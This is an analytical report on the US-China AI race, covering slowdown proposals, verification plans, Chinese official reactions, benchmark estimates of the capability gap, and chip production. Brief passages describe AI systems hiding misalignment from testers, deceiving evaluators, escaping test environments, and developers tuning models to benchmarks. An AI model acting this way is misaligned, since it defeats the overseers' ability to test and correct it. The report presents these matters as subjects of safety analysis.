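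This disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. If Lifland is right, even the 24-month lead in Anthropic's better scenario would be too short to allow enough caution. The length of the lead matters a great deal if alignment would take only a year or two of work.

### Whether widening the lead would provoke China

Amodei's plan is to hold China back now and seek its cooperation later. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips the American advantage depends on, so a conflict there could destroy the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution.

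Beijing's first reaction was hostile. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof of American "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

Anthropic argues the opposite, that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, and that a large advantage deters aggression. In September, the same month as the ministry's complaint and while export controls were in force, the two governments agreed on their channel for reporting AI incidents. This only weakly supports Anthropic's view, because reporting incidents doesn't require either country to slow down.

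Alexander has a different reply, aimed at people who would sell chips to China to keep the American lead small enough not to alarm Beijing. He argues that they can't also oppose safety rules on the ground that the rules might shrink the lead.

### What the proposers gain

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, and trading began on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay.

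Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever that company is based, as Chhabra told the Senate. Amodei also agrees with Karpf that self-regulation is not enough and wants the law to bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

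A legally required waiting period would delay Anthropic's own research, while the chip restrictions would do the company very little harm. The restrictions would hurt Nvidia and Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the case for them needs support from people who don't stand to gain.

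## The view that the race is misdescribed or cannot be won by haste

Trump and Amodei disagree about slowing down, but both think a country can win by staying ahead. Some critics reply that the United States and China want different things from AI, or that AI development has no finish line. Others argue that a country that builds an AI system it can't control will lose along with everyone else, so it gains nothing by being first. People can accept either argument without the other.

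### Frontier and diffusion strategies

A country can put most of its effort into building the most capable model (a frontier strategy) or try to get good-enough AI into as many factories, hospitals and products as it can (a diffusion strategy). Chan of the Brookings Institution describes Chinese policy as a diffusion strategy, and spending plans broadly fit his account. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in three years. Beijing has made robots and other physical uses of AI a priority of its latest five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion venture capital fund. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

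If Chan is right, a pause in training frontier models would do little harm to American companies in the competition China cares about most, because they could keep selling the models they already have. Rules that made AI harder to use in hospitals or factories would hurt them more.

But some Chinese developers want to reach the frontier. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. Chinese laboratories are also working on coding and on long tasks that a model carries out alone, and automating AI research would require both abilities. Chan attributes the focus on diffusion partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so that focus might not last once the shortage ends.

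China is trying to end its chip shortage. Chan compares its semiconductor programme to the Manhattan Project, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the American-led controls. The resulting chips could be used to train frontier models as well as to run factories. Chan's account therefore describes what China is doing now better than it predicts what China would do with plenty of chips.

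### A competition without a finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that either country could win for good, whatever its aims. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to keep catching up in this way. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, threatening it into submission or destroying its ability to do AI research. They think politicians who want to do that should say so openly, and they doubt such an attempt would work against China, because many Chinese nuclear weapons are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

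They accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to copy, while AI methods spread through papers, products and poached researchers. They argue that OpenAI's o1 moved the contest from compute to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. But compute still matters a great deal. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough compute to serve them.

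Arbel and Tokson see recursive self-improvement as the one possible route to a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it enough for others to catch up. Even a temporary lead could be dangerous, though, because a country that had far better hacking tools for six months could do a lot of damage.

People who hold this view also worry that talk of a race could help create one. Each country sees the other's investment as preparation for an attack and invests more in response, which leaves both less secure.

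### Qian's argument that fear outruns the evidence

In December 2026, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued that "but China" is more a psychological problem than a capability problem. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. She asked how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, she thinks the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", in which case no lead would be enough.

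Qian traces the fear to six beliefs about Chinese strengths. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern what happens to models once they are built (commercial success, use of open-weight models and diffusion). She thinks people who hold these beliefs often mistake China's ambitions for achievements or generalize too much from a few examples.

Several prominent researchers have returned to China from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

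Qian is similarly doubtful about data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers, so laboratories in both countries pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western internet. China's industry for the specialised data that post-training needs is at a very early stage. She also argues that electricity can't make up for a lack of chips.

For each belief, she asks whether the supposed advantage would change frontier progress during a period of pacing. This is a good test for a delay of months, but it is less informative about a ten-year slowdown, which would give China time to train more researchers and make more chips.

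Her claim about psychology is harder to check, since it rests largely on conversations and on her reading of American policy. It also depends on the measured gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese models caught up, the fear would no longer exceed what the evidence supports.

### Why a careless winner would lose too

Hegseth treats imperfect alignment as a risk worth taking to win. Several researchers reply that this makes no sense for superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. If nobody can control such a system, the country that built it can't use it to dominate anyone, and its own people are in as much danger as its rival's. Arbel and Tokson call building such a system before solving alignment "collective suicide with extra steps".

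Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, argued in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to their owners than AI will be, because a country's own warheads are extremely unlikely to explode by accident. He thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. A system might also hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, in which case its developers couldn't find the fault by testing and fix it.

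This argument applies only to systems that nobody can control. A developer that skimped on testing a weaker system might end up with a hacking tool that sometimes misbehaves but still does most of what an army wants. A careless country could gain quite a lot this way before its carelessness became fatal.

### Plan A and other proposals for a deal

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation and not a prediction, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20%.

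The two governments would not have to trust each other. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how each could check on the other:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them.
2. They trace existing chips through customer records and by finding large data centres, which are hard to hide. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of the chips.
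3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

A country could hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and train a secret model on them. The paper calculates that, with so few chips, the country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid recursive self-improvement.

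Under the plan, companies would keep developing AI, but below a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. They would publish their research methods but not their models' weights. In the mid-2030s, they would pause development with AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment.

If the deal collapsed, each side could disable the data centres the other had built since signing it. Kokotajlo suggests giving the rival kill switches, or building new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking its opponent's home territory.

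The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to stop sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and halt dangerous research until it can proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe applications.

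*The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), a RealClearWire opinion piece, makes the same distinction between applications and superintelligence. It proposes that countries compete hard over uses such as drug discovery and even drone warfare, but that nobody be allowed to build superintelligence. If Chan is right about Beijing's goals, China would give up fairly little under such a deal, though DeepSeek and Alibaba might disagree.

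Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle which country stays ahead. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks these concessions would make the deal attractive to Beijing and unacceptable to Washington, while a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo agrees that sharing the algorithms is a serious concession. He proposes that the United States lock in part of its compute advantage in return, and says the two sides could bargain over the balance.

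Some readers of Plan A objected that if researchers found a much more efficient way to train AI, someone might build superintelligence on modest hardware, which inspecting large data centres would not prevent. The reply is that the plan also slows progress in algorithms. Alexander concedes that no such deal is likely to last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He therefore wants the slowdown to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

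### Whether both governments believe in the danger

The argument about careless winners should change a government's policy only if it thinks the danger is high. A president who put the chance of losing control at 1% might accept that risk to avoid Chinese dominance, but at 50%, racing would be very hard to justify. Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50%, while Trump has called the dangers a hoax. Semafor reports that Plan A's critics also include people who want to speed up AI and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

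One government's belief in the danger would not be enough to stop the race. If American leaders saw the danger but expected China to build superintelligence anyway, they might prefer to build it first because they expected to be more careful. Amodei's case for keeping the lead depends partly on this reasoning, which works only if the extra care makes a real difference. If both countries would lose control anyway, building it first would only make the disaster happen sooner.

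Kokotajlo suspects that Chinese leaders don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and think time is on their side. He doesn't expect them to want a deal as long as they believe both. But he also sees reasons for a deal other than that risk. China might realise that it is losing and prefer an enforced tie. Americans might worry that a president or chief executive with superintelligence could become a dictator. Both countries also have reason to fear a war over who gets superintelligence first.

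Since publishing the plan, he has come to think the United States should regulate its own companies first and approach China about a deal if China races ahead recklessly.

### Beijing's response

Chinese state media treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. On 14 September, the state-owned *China Daily* called the American executives' appeals "self-serving" and accused them of trying to slow China's progress, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the newspaper also wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and welcomed the planned safety dialogue.

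A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The editorial objected to who would be slowed and who would write the rules, not to the claim that AI is dangerous.

Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger themselves. On the day of the *China Daily* editorial, a state standards body released a safety framework whose drafters wrote that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and might develop beyond human control, according to The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The framework also covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. But it is non-binding guidance, as technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian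 Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

Xi Jinping said in July that the world must keep AI under human control, and in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept". An account affiliated with the state broadcaster later warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

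Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited by The Korea Times. But only five of ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. The growth in research is strong evidence that Chinese institutions take the risks seriously enough to study them, but much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders would slow development.

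### Where the talks stand

Official talks on AI safety had been suspended for two years when Trump and Xi discussed reviving them in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, after meeting China's Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

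During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up the channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu noted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's usefulness will depend on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

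Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the White House's preferred term for AI.) Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Reports from late November describe the leaders' meeting but no separate session of the AI dialogue.

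Nothing the two governments have announced would slow either country's AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Chan told AFP before the meeting that Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident in the American lead, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The presidents will probably next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

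## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Almost every position in this debate depends on how far ahead the US is, and 2026 estimates varied widely. In the spring, Stanford University put the gap at 2.7%, while the US government's AI testing centre put it at eight months. In July, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the gap as gone. The evaluators tested different skills and used different units, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

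### Percentages, points and months

Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead of its closest Chinese rival in March and that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The American model led by 39 points, which means that people preferred it about 56% of the time.

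The 39-point gap means little as a percentage, because the rating scale has no natural zero. Both ratings were around 1,450. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, people would still prefer the American model 56% of the time, but the percentage gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. Votes also depend on what people ask, and many everyday questions are too easy to distinguish the best models.

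The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used only benchmarks it had chosen in advance. Two were held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the tasks.

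CAISI borrows its method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability p that a model solves a task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds that a model succeeds at a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI rescales ability so that a 400-point difference again means ten times the odds.

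OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If DeepSeek's model solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. But if DeepSeek's model solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would reach 99.6%, so the two would score almost the same on a benchmark full of such tasks.

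CAISI put the gap at eight months because DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

Other evaluators' scores can also be used to measure the gap in both performance and time. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. A Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out about four months before it, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

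### What the main tests found

The gap varied greatly between the skills that CAISI tested. These are six of its nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school competition maths) | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in public software) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79% | 46% |
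| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, held out) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32%, partly estimated |

GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

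The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps into one attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

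*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models. The two institutes tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence of how the models compare than of how well they would do against a real company.

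The institutes also ran ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives models 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser and asks them to build exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, largely closed that gap when it came out in August, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described the two models as similarly strong at building exploits on their own.

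GLM-5.3 was further behind on a broader measure of hacking, Epoch AI's index of several hacking benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This gap covers only hacking, though Tom's Hardware later reported it as a gap in "intelligence". The security firm Irregular also saw weaknesses in long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage scenarios, while leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

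The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the longest record of general ability. Its method resembles CAISI's, but it also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

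Points on this index don't convert neatly into months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months, since January. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, eight points would take about seven months. The two figures probably differ because scores jump when new models come out, so the number of months depends on which American release an evaluator counts as the match.

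### How Kimi K3 could seem both level and months behind

In July, Kimi K3's third place on Artificial Analysis's index convinced some analysts that Chinese models had drawn level with American ones. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. He thought the model had disproved the common belief that China was six to eight months behind.

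*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of the model's ECI score. Artificial Analysis gave 58% of its index's weight to short coding problems and agent tasks, and did not adjust for how hard each benchmark was. The blogger considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor measure of general ability.

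Kimi K3 was at the frontier in some skills. It beat every American model at building web pages in Arena's tests. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Such code speeds up experiments, so this skill could help a laboratory automate its research. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

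Arena's votes are a reasonable guide to whether customers would be content with a Chinese model. They are much less useful for judging who will automate AI research first. For that question, the large gap CAISI found on long programming tasks deserves more attention.

### What could make the figures wrong

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long documents. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's.

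Developers can also train towards well-known tests, which makes a model look better than it is. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times. American companies also train towards tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle tuning to benchmarks standard practice across much of the industry, but suggests that Z.ai cares slightly more about public rankings because they affect its share price.

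Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected such tuning in Kimi K3, which he described in *Import AI 465* as very strong on the usual benchmarks but somewhat brittle. Anthropic competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot, and Clark offered this as an impression. The evidence about GLM-5.3 is more direct. Irregular tested whether the model could find flaws in open-source software. In about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, the model was helped by code it had reconstructed from memory, so it may have been remembering a known flaw instead of discovering it.

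Private tests avoid most of this problem, but outsiders can't check them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It is unclear which way politics would push CAISI's estimate, since officials might prefer a long lead to show that their policies were working, or a short one to build support for faster building or tighter export controls.

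CAISI's result also rests partly on public tests, including the hacking challenges on which DeepSeek V4 Pro fell furthest behind GPT-5.5. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one benchmark to check that it was running the model properly, and Tveit Ihle, working separately with private tests, found a similar gap. Still, nobody outside the centre can confirm the PortBench scores, and CAISI's estimate would be more convincing if another institute were allowed to run the test.

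Evaluators may also fail to get an open-weight model's best performance. Doing so, which researchers call elicitation, can take special prompts, suitable software and a lot of computing time. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. That is a large difference near the top of the scale, where a fall from 97% to 90% more than triples the error rate.

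UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests on Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Measuring by release dates understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and after the announcement only selected organisations could use it. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, counting from public release dates and leaving out Mythos and its successors. Chinese developers presumably also use their models internally before releasing them, so release dates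 understate the lead only by the extra time that American developers wait. The blogger scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing could add about a month.

### How long China would need to catch up

The figures in months all measure how long ago American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now. But the argument that the US would lose its lead if it paused depends on how long Chinese developers will need to reach today's American level. The two numbers are equal only if both countries progress steadily and at the same speed.

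scaling01 estimated that American models had reached Kimi K3's level of ability 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. At their recent pace, Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 in late December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This second estimate is uncertain, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai.

Some Chinese developers expected to catch up faster. In June, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told Elon Musk that China would match Fable 5 before the end of 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). Musk had predicted early 2027. Fable 5 came out in June, so Tang expected China to match it in less than seven months.

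American models have improved since then. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Fable 5 had scored 160 five months earlier, so the frontier rose about as much in those five months as it previously had in a year.

Kimi K3's preliminary score was 155.5, and Moonshot and Z.ai had each been gaining roughly 14 to 16 points a year. At that pace, a Chinese developer starting from Kimi K3's score would reach 174 between September and November 2027, 10 to 12 months after Fable 5.2 came out. This rough extrapolation leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Chinese progress might slow if American developers paused and left less to copy.

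The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured. The backward-looking gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Evaluators tend to test important models soon after release, so they often measure the gap at its narrowest.

### Whether the gap is closing

From 2023 to mid-2026, the gap in months on broad tests fluctuated with no clear long-term trend. At the end of 2025, Chinese progress looked slow. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model and did worse than the older Claude Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering. By summer 2026, CAISI had measured a gap of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2, and AISI had found its narrower gap in hacking.

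Some people in China believe the gap has narrowed much more. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, estimated that it had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, who used to head a government research academy, considered Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu's description fits the pattern in CAISI's scores better than Zhang's single figure.

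The Decoder objected that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady one. Some of this disagreement could be about units. If American models improve faster and faster while Chinese ones stay eight months behind, the gap grows in points but not in months. CAISI puts the American lead at roughly eight months. According to The Decoder, CAISI's hacking results since early 2025 show models from both countries improving, with the Chinese ones consistently behind.

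Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of index. Using data up to July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on Artificial Analysis's index in late 2027, but on the ECI the two trend lines never crossed.

Figures from the autumn look even harder to reconcile. On 9 October, China Daily reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap had fallen to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. By late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28% behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index.

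Anthropic had released a much stronger model in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. In November, the top Chinese model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 47, so GLM-5.3's score must have fallen by at least 13 points even though the model had not become worse. Scores from before and after the change therefore can't show a trend.

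In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at three to six months for open-weight models. Tom's Hardware suggested that it might grow to as much as nine months, a forecast based on tighter access to chips and stronger barriers to copying.

The gap probably narrowed to about four to six months on broad tests between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, and then widened in the autumn. The evidence for the widening is recent and comes mostly from new American models, so the next Chinese flagship model could close part of the gap again.

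Evaluators could settle much of the argument about the size of the gap by running Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and the newest American models on tasks that no developer has seen. They would need to give each model the same computing budget, let its developer advise on the set-up, and have institutes in more than one country repeat the test.

The date when a Chinese model first reaches Mythos Preview's level on the ECI will be the most useful one for judging the trend. The trend for Chinese models as a group suggests this will happen between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027, roughly 9 to 14 months after Mythos Preview. Chinese developers are speeding up if it happens sooner, and have fallen behind their earlier pace if it hasn't happened by the summer of 2027.

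## Whether China could outbuild the United States

China builds power plants and data centres faster than the United States does, but it can't yet make or buy enough advanced chips to fill those data centres. The shortage starts with the machines that print chips, and it is now worst in the memory that sits beside the chips. Electricity, construction and money limit a country only once it has chips to install, so for now they mostly limit the United States.

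### Chip-making machines

Factories print circuits on silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of these machines to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses an older generation of machines and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and costs more.

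China's SMIC fits about half as many transistors in the same area as Taiwan's TSMC. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process should increase that density by only about 20%. TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain about twice SMIC's until 2030.

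The machines limit the quality of Chinese chips more than their number. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. (A die is one piece of silicon, and Huawei's current chip uses two.)

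China is trying to build its own EUV machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cited reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed for volume production by 2027. Epoch AI later wrote that Chinese machines are unlikely before 2030.

### Advanced chips

Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure a chip's arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950, is worth about half an H100. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the Ascend 950's peak arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

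Nvidia also makes more chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e |

That is a ratio of about 25 to one. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from CFR, reached a similar figure with more generous assumptions. If Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would still fall from 4% of Nvidia's computing power to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly.

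Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's fastest network joins 72 chips in a rack, while Huawei plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year. Data moving between distant chips has to pass through shared links, which can become congested. Software can reduce this congestion by keeping the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much congestion slows its systems.

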